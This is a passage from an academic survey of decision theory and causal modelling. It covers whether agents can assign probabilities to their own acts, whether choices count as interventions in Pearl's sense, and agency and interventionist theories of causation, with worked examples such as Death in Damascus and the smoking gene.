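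Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. How much a decision maker likes an act depends on what she expects to result from it and how much she likes those results, not on the act's own probability. She picks the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may", and nobody could infer that probability from her choices or preferences. Spohn argues that decision models should contain only what can be inferred from choices and preferences, so they should leave out act probabilities. Levi agrees and calls act credences "a useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation.

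The umbrella owner doesn't need a probability for taking the umbrella, because it cancels out when she compares her options. But that doesn't show that she has no such probability. Hájek borrows a comparison from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In Leonard Savage's standard version of decision theory, how much the agent would like an event for its own sake, such as rain, doesn't matter to her decision because her choice has no effect on the event, yet people still like some events better than others. Hájek adds that a diner who is still choosing can judge that she is more likely to drink red wine than a shot of petrol.

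Rabinowicz asks why anyone should discard a harmless probability. If the umbrella owner estimated last week, on good evidence, how likely she was to take the umbrella today, and still remembers the evidence, then she has learned nothing by starting to deliberate that undermines the estimate. The estimate might even save her time, since she can give less thought to unattractive options that she is unlikely to choose. Spohn replies, in private correspondence that Rabinowicz quotes, that this wrongly treats decision theory as a theory of how deliberation proceeds. His reply is a fair answer to the point about saving time, but it is less convincing where an act's probability changes which act is best.

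### When an act's probability affects its value

The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Rabinowicz takes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted she would be in. Let his predictions be right 90% of the time in either case, and let survival be worth 1 and death 0 (the numbers are invented). If p is her credence that she will go to Aleppo, the probability that Death is there is

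0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Causal decision theory evaluates acts by their effects, and weighs their outcomes by the probabilities of circumstances that the acts can't influence. Death's whereabouts are such a circumstance, so

EU(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8p

EU(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If she is 70% sure that she will go to Aleppo, going is worth 0.34 and staying is worth 0.66, so she has reason to stay. But once her credence in going drops to 0.3, the values reverse and she has reason to go. The calculation depends on her credence about what she will do, and its results keep changing that credence.

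In 1990, Brian Skyrms built a theory of *deliberational dynamics* on this kind of feedback. As Hájek summarises it, the agent starts with credences in her options and uses them to compute expected utilities. She then raises her credence in each option that does better than the status quo, and repeats the process. If the traveller adjusts her credence in small enough steps, it settles at 0.5, where both cities are equally good. If the journey to Aleppo also lowered her utility by 0.2, her credence would settle at 0.375. Frank Arntzenius adopts this picture in his deliberational decision theory, where rational deliberation ends when the credences reach an equilibrium, even if the agent is still far from certain what she will do. Both treat deliberation largely as the revision of credences about one's own acts.

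Evidential decision theory evaluates each act by the probabilities of outcomes *given* that act, so it puts the traveller's chance of survival at 0.1 in either city, whatever p is. Richard Jeffrey's original version assigned a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's acts, and defined P(S | A) as P(S and A) / P(A). But Rabinowicz points out that an evidential theorist can keep the conditional probabilities without assigning probabilities to the acts. Hájek, too, would prefer to treat conditional probabilities as basic, for reasons unrelated to deliberation.

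Jeffrey's notion of *ratifiability*, from the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, lies between the two. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it. Neither of the traveller's options is ratifiable. If she has decided on Aleppo, Death is there with probability 0.9 and she would do better to stay in Damascus, and the reverse holds if she has decided on Damascus. In the smoking gene story, only smoking is ratifiable. If the woman has decided to smoke, her risk of cancer is 0.243 whether or not she goes through with it, so smoking is better by the 5 units of pleasure. If she has decided to abstain, the risk is 0.085 either way, and smoking is again better by 5. These calculations use probabilities given a decision and do not require a probability for the decision itself. A defender of the strong thesis who treats conditional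 probabilities as basic could therefore accept ratifiability, but not deliberational dynamics, which requires a value for p.

Game theorists also use act credences. In a *correlated equilibrium*, players choose their acts in response to signals, and no player can gain by deviating. In 1987 Robert Aumann argued that rational players will reach such an equilibrium. His argument assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for every combination of acts, so each player can calculate probabilities for her own acts by summing over the combinations. Rabinowicz doesn't know whether the argument can work without that assumption. He is less worried about another common assumption, that all players know that all of them are rational. Under that assumption, a player who can work out the rational solution could rule out some of her own options in advance. But for most purposes it is enough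 that each player believes the *others* to be rational, believes that they believe the same of the others, and so on.

Spohn's claim that act probabilities play no role in choice thus holds for the umbrella problem but not for the traveller's, at least if causal decision theory is correct. Levi can keep the claim general by denying that the traveller faces a proper decision problem. That seems hard to accept, because her predicament is intelligible and she has to do something.

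### Freedom and evidence about oneself

Many people who find the strong thesis attractive are moved less by bets than by a feeling that free choice and prediction don't mix. Rabinowicz traces the idea to Kant's distinction between seeing an action as a natural event and seeing it as free. Hájek takes a more explicit version from the philosopher Jennie Louise, who discusses it without clearly endorsing it:

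1. Deliberating presupposes that one is an agent who can act on reasons.
2. Predicting one's act presupposes that one is merely an object, pushed around by causes outside one's control.
3. So anyone who does both at once makes contradictory assumptions about herself.

Hájek rejects the second premise. The friend can predict whether the umbrella owner will take her umbrella and still regard her as fully an agent, perhaps by imagining herself in the owner's place. Huw Price argues instead that an agent has no evidence, from her own point of view, about what she will choose. But the umbrella owner knows her own record at least as well as her friend does, and she may also notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect.

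James Joyce goes further and holds that agency requires beliefs about one's own acts. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his 2002 paper at length. Joyce agrees with Spohn that an act's probability should not appear in the formula for its expected utility, though in a case like the traveller's it can still affect the probabilities of the circumstances. He also agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But to see an act as under her control, an agent must believe that deciding on it will bring it about, and he thinks this commits her to probabilities for both the decision and the act. On his account, she becomes more confident that she is deciding on an option as it comes to look better than the others, and she has decided once she is certain. These beliefs can go beyond her earlier evidence because they are self-fulfilling.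 If she is certain that she has decided on the umbrella, her certainty makes it true. In a later paper, Joyce concludes that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, defends part of the intuition about freedom with an example from Berislav Marušić. A woman who has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions is thinking about running a marathon. In a variant, she is sure to keep up her training but needs to win a place in a lottery with a 30% chance of success. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova thinks the runner herself should view them differently, because sticking to her training is up to her and winning the lottery isn't. If she treats her own perseverance as a lottery, she makes a factual mistake that may contribute to her failure. But ignoring the 30% would also be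 a mistake, like that of a smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit and so may try without support. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't eliminate it. She suggests that the runner may be more than 30% confident of success, or should perhaps hold the 30% less firmly than she would for a lottery, but leaves the details open.

These cases give reasons not to ignore one's track record, but they don't test the strong thesis as Levi understands it. Levi allows the runner to assign a probability to whether she will train on a wet morning in February, because that is a later choice. By his standard, starting to train might be one of her present options, but running the marathon isn't, because she can't be sure that deciding to run it will result in her running it.

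### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi agree on more than they think. They begin with Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 proposed to define degrees of belief by an agent's choices among gambles. The gambles are like a row of switches that the agent can set as she likes, and the settings reveal how strongly she believes various things. A gamble on how she will set one of the switches just adds a prize to one of its positions, so it reveals nothing about her beliefs. Ramsey's model therefore has no act credences, by construction. It is also trivial to build a model that has them, by giving the agent a phone with an assistant that forecasts her behaviour from her past purchases and restaurant bookings, and counting its forecasts among her credences. Whether the strong thesis is true depends on what one calls a credence and what one counts as part of the agent.

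Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief. Ramsey and Levi use "belief" only for states that respond to evidence, which intentions don't do in the usual way. Liu and Price think Joyce differs from Ramsey and Levi on little else, since all three deny that an agent decides what to do by consulting evidence about what she will do.

They trace this common ground to what philosophers call *transparency*. Someone who asks herself whether she believes that it is raining answers by considering whether it is raining, not by examining her own mind. Richard Moran, whose account they adopt, extends the point to action. He holds that a person normally answers "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, describe a bed and breakfast where the owner asks a guest each morning whether he wants toast, and whether he expects to order toast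 tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a prediction. One day the owner asks whether he wants toast and whether he expects to order toast *today*. While he is still deciding, he can answer the second question only by answering the first.

The same paper answers Hájek's complaint that the strong thesis leaves gaps in an agent's beliefs. Her credences about her own acts would vanish when she began to deliberate and reappear when she stopped, although the standard Bayesian rule permits changes of belief only in response to evidence. Liu and Price compare this agent to a detective who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, learned something new over lunch, and is still thinking it through. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75%, and there is no new figure yet. Any reasoner who takes time to update will have gaps like this. One could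 also say that the detective still has the old credence but has stopped relying on it, which Liu and Price treat as a difference in wording.

This diagnosis works well for Joyce and Levi. It works less well for the traveller, because a number for p affects where she should go, whatever we call that number. Liu and Price allow that an agent who deliberates in several steps can form a credence from the intention she has reached so far and use it in the next step. On their view, deliberation crowds out prediction only *within* a step. This is a much weaker claim than Levi's, and Skyrms could accept it.

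### What the omission in a diagram commits a modeller to

A modeller can leave a decision node without a distribution whether or not agents can assign probabilities to their own choices. If the strong thesis is true, the agent has no distribution to enter. If Hájek is right, she may have one, but the modeller can still leave it out of the umbrella diagram. Spohn's uselessness argument, taken by itself, supports only the claim that decision models should not contain act probabilities. That claim is weaker than the claim that no such probabilities exist, but it is enough to justify omitting the distribution.

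No one in the debate denies that onlookers can assign probabilities to an agent's choices. The umbrella owner's friend can use a chance node in her own diagram to represent what she expects the owner to do. Levi says that the same proposition can describe an act in one decision problem and a state of the world in another. This would explain why the same medical treatment can be a decision node for the patient and a chance node for the provider.

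The omission does cause trouble for the traveller. Death made his prediction before she chose, so his location can't be a descendant of her decision in a causal diagram, and its probability should be the same under every policy. But if she thinks he predicts well, that probability depends on how likely she is to go to Aleppo. To represent her problem, a modeller has to add a common cause of her choice and the prediction, or let the prediction depend on her policy. Spohn himself later developed models in which decisions have causes.

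## Whether choosing is intervening

If decisions have causes, an agent's choice is evidence about those causes, and the agent has to decide whether to count that evidence when it compares its options. Pearl says it should not, and he evaluates an option d as do(D = d), which leaves beliefs about the decision's causes unchanged.

For the woman in the smoking gene story, this changes what she should do. Suppose that the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 units to her (instead of the 5 assumed earlier) and that cancer is still a loss of 100. Her expected utilities are

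| | Smoke | Abstain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioning on the act | 10 − 24.3 = −14.3 | −8.5 |
| Intervening on the act | 10 − 14 = −4 | −14 |

Conditioning favours abstaining by about 5.8 units. Intervening favours smoking by 10, which is just the value of the pleasure.

In *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl distinguishes an act treated as an explained reaction, which has incoming arrows from its causes and is therefore evidence about them, from an act treated as a decision, which has no incoming arrows. He concludes, in verse, that people should never use the evidence an act provides about its motives to decide whether to perform it.

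He also gives a medical example to show that statistics alone can't settle what to do. Eighty patients have the following recovery rates:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug looks harmful for men and for women, but it looks helpful overall because men recover more often and also take it more often. A doctor who relied on conditional probabilities would withhold the drug from men and from women but prescribe it to a patient whose gender she didn't know. Half the patients are men, so the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% under do(drug) and 50% under do(no drug), which means the drug is harmful.

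Now suppose that the rows stand for high and low blood pressure after treatment, which the drug affects, with every count unchanged. The bottom row then gives the right answer, and the drug is helpful. The statistics are the same in both cases but the right prescriptions are opposite, so the doctor needs to know what causes what.

Conditioning can also hide a harm. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, imagines that smoking causes lung cancer, but a gene both makes people smoke and protects them from cancer, so the two effects exactly offset each other in the population. In an example with invented numbers, half the population carries the gene, and 75% of carriers and 25% of non-carriers smoke. Carriers have a cancer risk of 0.25 if they smoke and 0.05 if they don't, while non-carriers have a risk of 0.65 if they smoke and 0.45 if they don't.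 Smokers and non-smokers then both have a cancer rate of 0.35, so an agent who conditions on the choice will smoke for the pleasure. But the risk is 0.45 under do(smoke) and 0.25 under do(no smoke), and the expected harm from the extra 0.20 is twice the value of the pleasure.

Some who brought the do-operator into decision theory were more cautious than Pearl. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that causal and evidential decision theorists disagree mostly about whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings it about. Schwarz's *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* explains that both sides can then use the same formula, which weighs outcomes by their probabilities given the act. Conditioning on an intervention gives the causal theorist's advice, and conditioning on the ordinary event gives the evidential theorist's. As Stern's *Decision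 and Intervention* (2019) points out, Glymour and Meek take no stand on which an agent should condition on. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extends their analysis and draws from their paper the lesson that causal decision theory should be understood in terms of interventions.

### Fixing a value, adopting a rule and observing behaviour

"Intervention" is ambiguous here because a decision node can represent a value somebody fixes or a rule somebody adopts. It can also represent behaviour somebody observes, and then nobody using the diagram is intervening. Pearl (2013), in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, treats "do x if you see z" and "do x with probability p if you see z" as extensions of do(x).

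Somebody who watches the umbrella owner follow her optimal policy gets different numbers from somebody who fixes her choice without looking at the forecast:

| | Rain, if umbrella | Rain, if no umbrella | Expected utility, if umbrella | Expected utility, if no umbrella |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observing her choice | 0.63 | 0.10 | 60 | 90.3 |
| Fixing her choice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 60 | 70 |

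In the top row, her days without the umbrella go much better than her days with it because she goes without it when the forecast is good. An observer who compared these days might conclude that she should get rid of the umbrella, but doing so would lower her expected utility from 78.8 to 70.

The bottom row misses something too. Neither 60 nor 70 is the value of her policy, because a constant can't respond to a forecast. Pearl connects the two kinds of intervention by showing that one can evaluate a conditional action from the effects of do(x) interventions. For a policy π without randomisation, the calculation is

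EU(π) = Σₒ P(o) × EU(do(π(o)) | o)

where o runs over the possible observations. For each forecast, take the option that the policy prescribes, fix the umbrella at that value, and weight the result by the forecast's probability. This gives 78.8. So once she has heard the forecast, she can think of herself as fixing a value. When she plans ahead, she is choosing a rule, and no single constant can represent that choice.

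### When seeing and doing agree

For an agent comparing its options after making its observations, it often doesn't matter whether it conditions or intervenes. Let o be everything the agent observes before a single decision in a causal diagram, and suppose that its policy π uses only o and a noise term that is independent of the other variables. As with the umbrella owner, the factor π(d | o) cancels when one conditions on d and o, provided that the policy sometimes chooses d after o. For any setting u of the chance variables that includes o, this leaves

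P^π(u | d, o) = P(u | d) / Σ P(u′ | d)

where the sum runs over all settings u′ that include o. To intervene, delete the factor π(d | o) at the start. The truncated factorisation then gives P(u | do(d)) = P(u | d), and conditioning this on o produces the same ratio. Therefore

P^π(u | d, o) = P(u | do(d), o)

In the umbrella example, the probability of rain given a rain forecast and an umbrella is 0.63 on both sides of this equation. If we don't condition on the forecast, the two sides are 0.63 and 0.30.

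The proof fails for the smoking population, because the factor for smoking is 0.75 in settings where the person has the gene and 0.25 in the others. Since nobody observes the gene, the sum includes both kinds of setting and the factor doesn't cancel. The same thing happens if the policy doesn't take the gene as an input but the agent's noise term is correlated with it.

Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, state a more general version with Pearl's *back-door condition*. In their terms, a set of variables Y satisfies the condition for a variable x if

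- intervening on x doesn't affect Y;
- for someone who knows x and Y, learning whether x arose by itself or through an intervention adds no information about the outcomes the agent cares about.

Those outcomes then have the same probabilities given Y whether one observes x, fixes x, or chooses a rule that produces x from Y. In Pearl's medical example, gender satisfies the condition for the drug. Blood pressure after treatment fails the first part because the drug changes blood pressure.

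### An intervention drawn as a decision

It is also possible to start from an intervention and draw it as a decision node. Shachter and Heckerman call a decision a *direct intervention* on x if it affects x and has no effect on any other uncertain variable except by way of x. An *atomic intervention* on x is a direct intervention whose options are exactly

- "idle", which leaves x to its usual causes;
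- one option for each possible value of x, which sets x to that value.

They attribute the idea to a 1993 paper by Pearl, who used it without a formal definition.

The smoking diagram needs one extra node for this, with an arrow into smoking and the options "idle", "smoke" and "abstain". When the node is idle, the gene influences smoking as before, and people who smoke have a cancer risk of 0.243. When it is set to "smoke", everyone smokes and the risk is 0.14. The same diagram now gives both risks. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber likewise argues that probabilities after an intervention can be considered a kind of conditional probability.

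The statistician Philip Dawid calls a node of this sort a *regime indicator*, since its value shows whether the data come from passive observation or from an intervention. Everitt and colleagues credit him with the idea behind the SCIM. He gives the node no probability distribution, because we can say what happens when a researcher runs an experiment without knowing how often she runs it. Stern's version has the same options, including "not intervening", but he treats the intervention as another cause of the variable, independent of its other causes, so it can have a probability.

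The translation explains an intervention as a decision without parents, so using it to prove that choices are interventions would be circular. But it makes the smoker's problem more precise. Either her choice is a setting of the extra node, or her deliberation is part of what happens at the smoking node while the extra node is idle.

### Acts that have causes

An atomic intervention on smoking is independent of the gene. The smoker's actual choice may not be, and Schwarz gives two reasons why an agent can't always assume that a suitable intervention exists. Applied to her case, they are:

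1. The gene and other factors in the model may fully determine whether she smokes. Then nothing is left over to act as an independent cause. She still has to make up her mind, and Schwarz sees no reason to deny that she has a real choice. He notes that few people think robots have free will of a kind that escapes causation, yet robots face decisions too.
2. There may be an independent cause of the wrong sort, such as random electrical fluctuations in her muscles that sometimes make her reach for a cigarette. These satisfy the technical definition of an intervention, but they have nothing to do with what she wants or believes. Conditioning on them would be an odd way to evaluate her choice.

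Pearl accepts that acts have causes. He calls free will an illusion and wants a computational model of how the mind produces the illusion, what it is useful for and whether the distortion is harmless. His rule is therefore advice about which model to use, and he can accept that another model would explain the same act.

Ismael's *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* defends using both models more fully. A mechanic who wants to understand a camshaft asks how its output would change if its input varied freely, although other parts constrain that input in a running engine. The camshaft model and the engine model don't contradict each other, since they hold different things fixed. Similarly, a person deciding what to do uses a model in which her act is a free variable, and a researcher studying the influence of family or culture uses one in which the act has causes. Ismael says that no variable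 is ever really cut off from its past, so the cutting is always hypothetical.

This answers the objection that acts can't be interventions because they have causes, but it doesn't show that the smoker should use the model with the cut. Ismael also makes the factual claim that in many interactions the will effectively randomises a variable and breaks its links with earlier causes. In the smoking story, this claim would be false if the gene works through what the smoker wants.

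The case for the cut is easiest to see in the population of 1,000. Smokers have an average expected utility of −14.3. If they had abstained, they would have had the same genes and the same cancers without the pleasure, and would have averaged −24.3. Non-smokers average −8.5 and would have averaged 1.5 if they had smoked. Everyone does better by smoking, although smokers do worse on average than non-smokers. An evidential decision theorist can accept these figures and still point out that the woman doesn't know which group she resembles, and that her choice is evidence about it. The disagreement is about whether she should care about that evidence when she can't change her genes.

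### What she can notice about herself

She may have better evidence about the gene than her choice. Suppose the gene influences smoking only by causing an urge, which 75% of carriers and 25% of non-carriers have, and that in the past people smoked if and only if they had the urge. If she notices the urge, her probability of having the gene rises to 0.43 and her risk of cancer to 0.243 before she decides. As long as her choice depends only on the urge and independent noise, the equation for seeing and doing applies, with the urge as her observation. Smoking is then worth −14.3 and abstaining −24.3, whether she conditions on her choice or treats it as an intervention. If she notices that she has no urge (and would enjoy smoking just as much), smoking is worth 1.5 and abstaining −8.5.

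Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where the tickle is the urge to smoke. It lets an evidential decision theorist recommend smoking without using the do-operator, but it requires the agent to notice every way the gene affects her choice. If the gene also makes her more inclined to give in to urges, or affects how she weighs distant risks, then smoking is still evidence of the gene after she has accounted for the urge.

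### Uncertainty about the causal model

A choice can be independent of a disease according to every causal model that an agent takes seriously and still be evidence about the disease. Schwarz develops an example of this from Stern's work. In a version about smoking, a woman is certain that her free choice has no causal connection to cancer but is evenly split between two hypotheses about the chances. On one, she has a 0.9 chance of freely choosing to smoke and a 0.9 chance of getting cancer. On the other, both chances are 0.1.

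If she supposes that she freely chooses to smoke, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, so her probability of cancer is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If she supposes that she freely abstains, the probability is 0.18. With the utilities from before, smoking is worth 10 − 82 = −72 and abstaining −18. She has conditioned on interventions, as Glymour and Meek suggest, but she still gives up a pleasure because of a correlation she knows isn't causal. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern mentions that evidence about an effect of the act can also produce such correlations. Someone who trusts a prophecy that she will develop a cough, and knows that both smoking and the gene cause coughs, should think she is more likely to have the gene if she abstains than if she smokes.

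Stern's remedy for uncertainty about the model builds on David Lewis's causal decision theory. Lewis has the agent consider *dependency hypotheses*, each of which specifies in full how everything she cares about depends on what she does. No human being can entertain hypotheses that detailed, so Stern replaces them with causal models. Schwarz writes the resulting formula as

EU(a) = Σ_K Cr(K) × Σₓ Cr(x | do(a), K) V(x)

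where K runs over the causal models, x over the outcomes, Cr is the agent's credence and V is the value of an outcome. The important part is Cr(K), the credence in each model *before* supposing that the agent performs a. In the example, both hypotheses keep a weight of 0.5, so cancer has a probability of 0.5 whatever she does. Smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50.

Schwarz then argues that the do in this formula is redundant, using Newcomb's problem as his illustration. The same reasoning works for the original smoking gene. Treat "I have the gene" and "I don't have it" as separate hypotheses, with credences of 0.2 and 0.8. Within each hypothesis, smoking is no evidence about cancer, so ordinary conditioning is enough:

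EU(smoke) = 0.2 × (10 − 50) + 0.8 × (10 − 5) = −4

EU(abstain) = 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × (−5) = −14

The do-operator gave the same values. The calculation keeps the probability of the gene at 0.2 for each option and requires no assumption about what kind of event her choice is. A causal decision theorist can therefore give Pearl's advice without claiming that choices are interventions in the technical sense. But she needs the right hypotheses, and in practice she would probably use a causal model to find them.

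Using records of other people's behaviour to predict the results of one's own acts requires a separate justification. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) start with models that map each action to a distribution over outcomes and make no further causal assumptions. They then ask which additional assumptions, mainly about symmetry, would justify treating an action as an intervention in an SCM.

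### Acts that have side effects

Even if choosing an act counts as intervening on the act, it may not count as intervening on what the agent wants to change. In Shachter and Heckerman's example, an upgrade should improve a computer system by fixing bugs. If the upgrade can also introduce new bugs, it affects the system's quality along a second path and is no longer a direct intervention on the bugs it was meant to fix. A model that represented the upgrade as do(bugs fixed) would overestimate its benefit.

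Their other example comes from a 1902 horror story in which a man wishes for wealth on a monkey's paw and gets it through his son's death. He intended an atomic intervention on wealth, which would not have affected his family's safety. His actual wish also affected his son, so the diagram needs an arrow from the wish to family safety.

A decision can also have too little influence on its target to be an atomic intervention. Shachter and Heckerman describe a trial in which a doctor assigns a treatment, but the patient's genotype also affects whether he takes the drug. The assignment is a direct intervention on taking the drug, since the drug can cure him only if he takes it. It isn't an atomic one, because it doesn't determine whether he takes the drug.

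These cases are compatible with evaluating the wish as do(wish) and the assignment as do(assignment). They show the risk of replacing the act with its intended result in the calculation. The smoking example makes a similar assumption by treating "smoke" as something she can simply set. If she decides today only to try to quit, the decision node should stand for trying, and smoking should be a chance node downstream of it.

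### Whether people treat their choices as interventions

Psychologists have tested the do reading as a description of how people reason. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) proposed that people make deliberate decisions by imagining interventions in simplified causal models. If so, people shouldn't treat the act they choose as a sign of its usual causes. *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures* (Nichols and Danks, 2007) summarises a 2005 experiment in which Sloman and Hagmayer told participants that two things were correlated and explained why. Participants wanted to act on the first thing to obtain the second when it caused the second, but were comparatively indifferent when a common cause explained the correlation.

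In *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, Hagmayer and Sloman (2009) report four experiments. In the first two, participants' choices depended on the causal structure of the scenario and not on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly, and the results suggest that they used causal models to predict the results of each option. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss limits to this, including faulty causal inferences such as self-deception.

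In a later test, *Causal reasoning in decision making* (Saito and Shimazaki, 2010) used a scenario with a common cause and asked participants for probabilities given a deliberate choice, an intervention or an observation. Estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, as the theory predicts, but they didn't change when the experimenters varied the base rate. In a second experiment, which varied the causal strengths, participants neglected the common cause.

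This supports the claim that people treat choices like interventions, but not that they calculate the effects of interventions correctly. The base rate of a common cause matters under do. If 40% of people had the smoking gene instead of 20%, the risk under do(smoke) would rise from 0.14 to 0.23. Participants may have cut the link between the act and its cause and then forgotten the cause. This mistake is often harmless when people compare two options, since a cause that the act can't influence adds the same risk to both.

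Nichols and Danks tested whether people can make good choices from causal relations learned by watching. They showed 48 students a series of plants with and without two fertilisers, and paid each student a dollar if the fertiliser they then chose made a plant bloom. When only one fertiliser worked, 45 of the 48 picked it. When both worked, 39 picked the stronger one. In a further test, they told 16 students that fertiliser produces nitrogen three times in four, and that nitrogen produces a bloom four times in five. Students earned $3 for a bloom if they used fertiliser and $1 if they added nitrogen directly. Eleven chose the fertiliser, which had the higher expected payoff ($1.80 against $0.80) but the lower chance of a bloom.

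The students clearly used what they had learned, but the results are weak evidence of whether they thought of themselves as intervening. The fertilisers in the first test were uncorrelated and had no common cause with blooming, so conditioning and intervening gave the same probabilities. When only one fertiliser worked, these were 0.75 for that one and 0.375 for the other. The scenarios with common causes are more informative.

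People's answers to Newcomb's problem are harder to interpret, because someone who thinks her choice can affect an earlier prediction may pick the option that evidential decision theory recommends while reasoning entirely about effects. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports one study in which most participants chose that option and a second in which most chose the option that causal decision theory recommends. The suggested explanation is that the second study controlled better for beliefs about backwards causation.

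Robinson, Sloman and colleagues list several possible reasons why people cooperate in games. One is that people treat cooperating as a sign of their own character and want to think of themselves as cooperative. Such a player would be using her choice as evidence about its causes, which Pearl's rule forbids.

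## Theories that define causation through agency

The usual answers to whether choosing is intervening take causation for granted. Some philosophers instead explain causation through the everyday experience of doing one thing to get another. R. G. Collingwood did so in 1940, Douglas Gasking in 1955 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1971. Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave the best-known version in 1993. On their *agency theory*, A causes B if and only if a free agent could use A as an effective means of bringing about B. If they are right, a decision node without a probability distribution needs no special defence, because causal arrows are themselves explained in terms of free choice.

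### Agent probabilities

Menzies and Price state their theory in terms of *agent probabilities*, which James Woodward explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. The agent probability of B given A is the probability of B if someone brought about A by a free act with no earlier causes. A causes B if this probability is higher than the unconditional probability of B. If the two are equal, any correlation between A and B is spurious. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of a storm because low pressure causes both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't make a storm more likely.

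In the smoking gene story, the agent probability of cancer given smoking is 0.14, the same as the unconditional probability. Smoking is therefore not a cause of cancer, even though 24.3% of smokers get it. Pearl also gets 0.14, by deleting the factor for smoking, but he needs the causal graph to know what will stay the same when he deletes it. Menzies and Price want the free act to explain what the arrows in the graph mean.

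Their comparison needs a small correction. If smoking did cause cancer, the unconditional probability of cancer would depend on how likely people are to smoke, and Levi and Spohn deny that a deliberating agent has a probability for her own act. Comparing the agent probability of the effect given A with its agent probability given not-A avoids this problem.

Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, describes the agent's point of view more abstractly. A deliberating agent separates what she can settle, directly or through something else, from what she holds fixed. She holds fixed anything she knows or could find out before choosing, because the same fact can't be both an input to her decision and something the decision will settle. Likewise, an information link in an influence diagram can't run to a decision from a variable downstream of it. Intervening means fixing something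 that isn't already fixed. Price's agent also can't know in advance which option she will take, which is close to Levi's weak thesis.

### Free acts that respond to circumstances

Woodward objects that a free act isn't enough. An experimenter might look up the atmospheric pressure and freely decide to set the barometer needle to match. The needle would then be correlated with storms but wouldn't cause them.

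The umbrella owner likewise acts freely when she follows the forecast, and the probability of rain is 0.63 on days when she takes the umbrella and 0.10 on days when she doesn't. If "bringing about A" includes adopting a rule for when to do A, the agency theory implies that taking the umbrella causes rain. The theory must therefore require the free act to fix A's value regardless of circumstances.

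Menzies and Price could reply that agent probabilities are assessed from the agent's own perspective, and that she has already heard the forecast. After a rain forecast, the probability of rain is 0.63 whether or not she takes the umbrella, so taking it doesn't cause rain. This reply works if she knows everything her choice responds to, but it fails for a smoker whose gene influences her deliberation without her noticing.

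Another of Woodward's examples is harder to answer in this way. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, but they recover more often because receiving treatment has a placebo effect. Even if her act is free and independent of everything else about the patients, taking the drug will still be correlated with recovery. Excluding this case requires a causal condition, that her act affect recovery only through the drug.

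### Interventions without agents

Woodward's own theory, *interventionism*, states such conditions openly and drops the agent. Let X be the supposed cause and Y the supposed effect. I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if

- I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes;
- I doesn't cause Y by a route that bypasses X;
- nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X;
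- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on a path from I through X to Y.

Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The placebo case fails the condition on routes from I to Y. The experimenter who consults the pressure and the umbrella owner both fail the condition on the causes of I. In the umbrella owner's case, whatever causes the rain also influences the forecast she follows.

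A natural event can satisfy all four conditions without anyone acting or intending anything, and scientists call such events natural experiments. A free human choice can fail the conditions, as the smoker's does if the gene influences her decision, because the gene also causes cancer by a route that bypasses smoking. On this theory, calling a choice an intervention is therefore a factual claim that may be false.

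### Circularity

Critics complain that "bringing about" is already a causal notion, so the agency theory defines causation in terms of itself. Menzies and Price answer with a comparison to colour. Defining a red object as one that looks red to normal observers in normal light isn't circular, because a child can learn what "looks red" means from samples. In the same way, everyone has experience from an early age of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, and can learn what "bringing about" means from that experience.

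Price now prefers a different answer. He wants to explain why creatures like us came to speak and think in causal terms, a project he calls philosophical anthropology, rather than to analyse causation. The anthropologist can use causal vocabulary freely, provided that the people she studies could have started talking about causes without already having the concept. They had to be agents, but they didn't have to think of themselves as agents. Price grants that the colour comparison wouldn't satisfy someone who asks what a world must contain to have causation in it, because agency would then be a special case of causation.

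Woodward accepts that his definition is circular in one sense, since recognising an intervention requires causal knowledge, but he argues that the circle isn't vicious. To find out whether X causes Y, an experimenter has to know what else her manipulation affects and what influences it, but she doesn't have to know whether X causes Y. If she did, she couldn't learn it from the experiment. The theory also isn't trivial, because rival theories disagree with it about particular cases. For example, if a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, Woodward counts the failure as a cause, whereas theories that require a transfer of energy or momentum don't.

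This answer is more useful to somebody drawing a diagram than either reply defending the agency theory, because Woodward's conditions list what to check. Learning a concept by acting doesn't settle which arrows to draw.

### Earthquakes and distant galaxies

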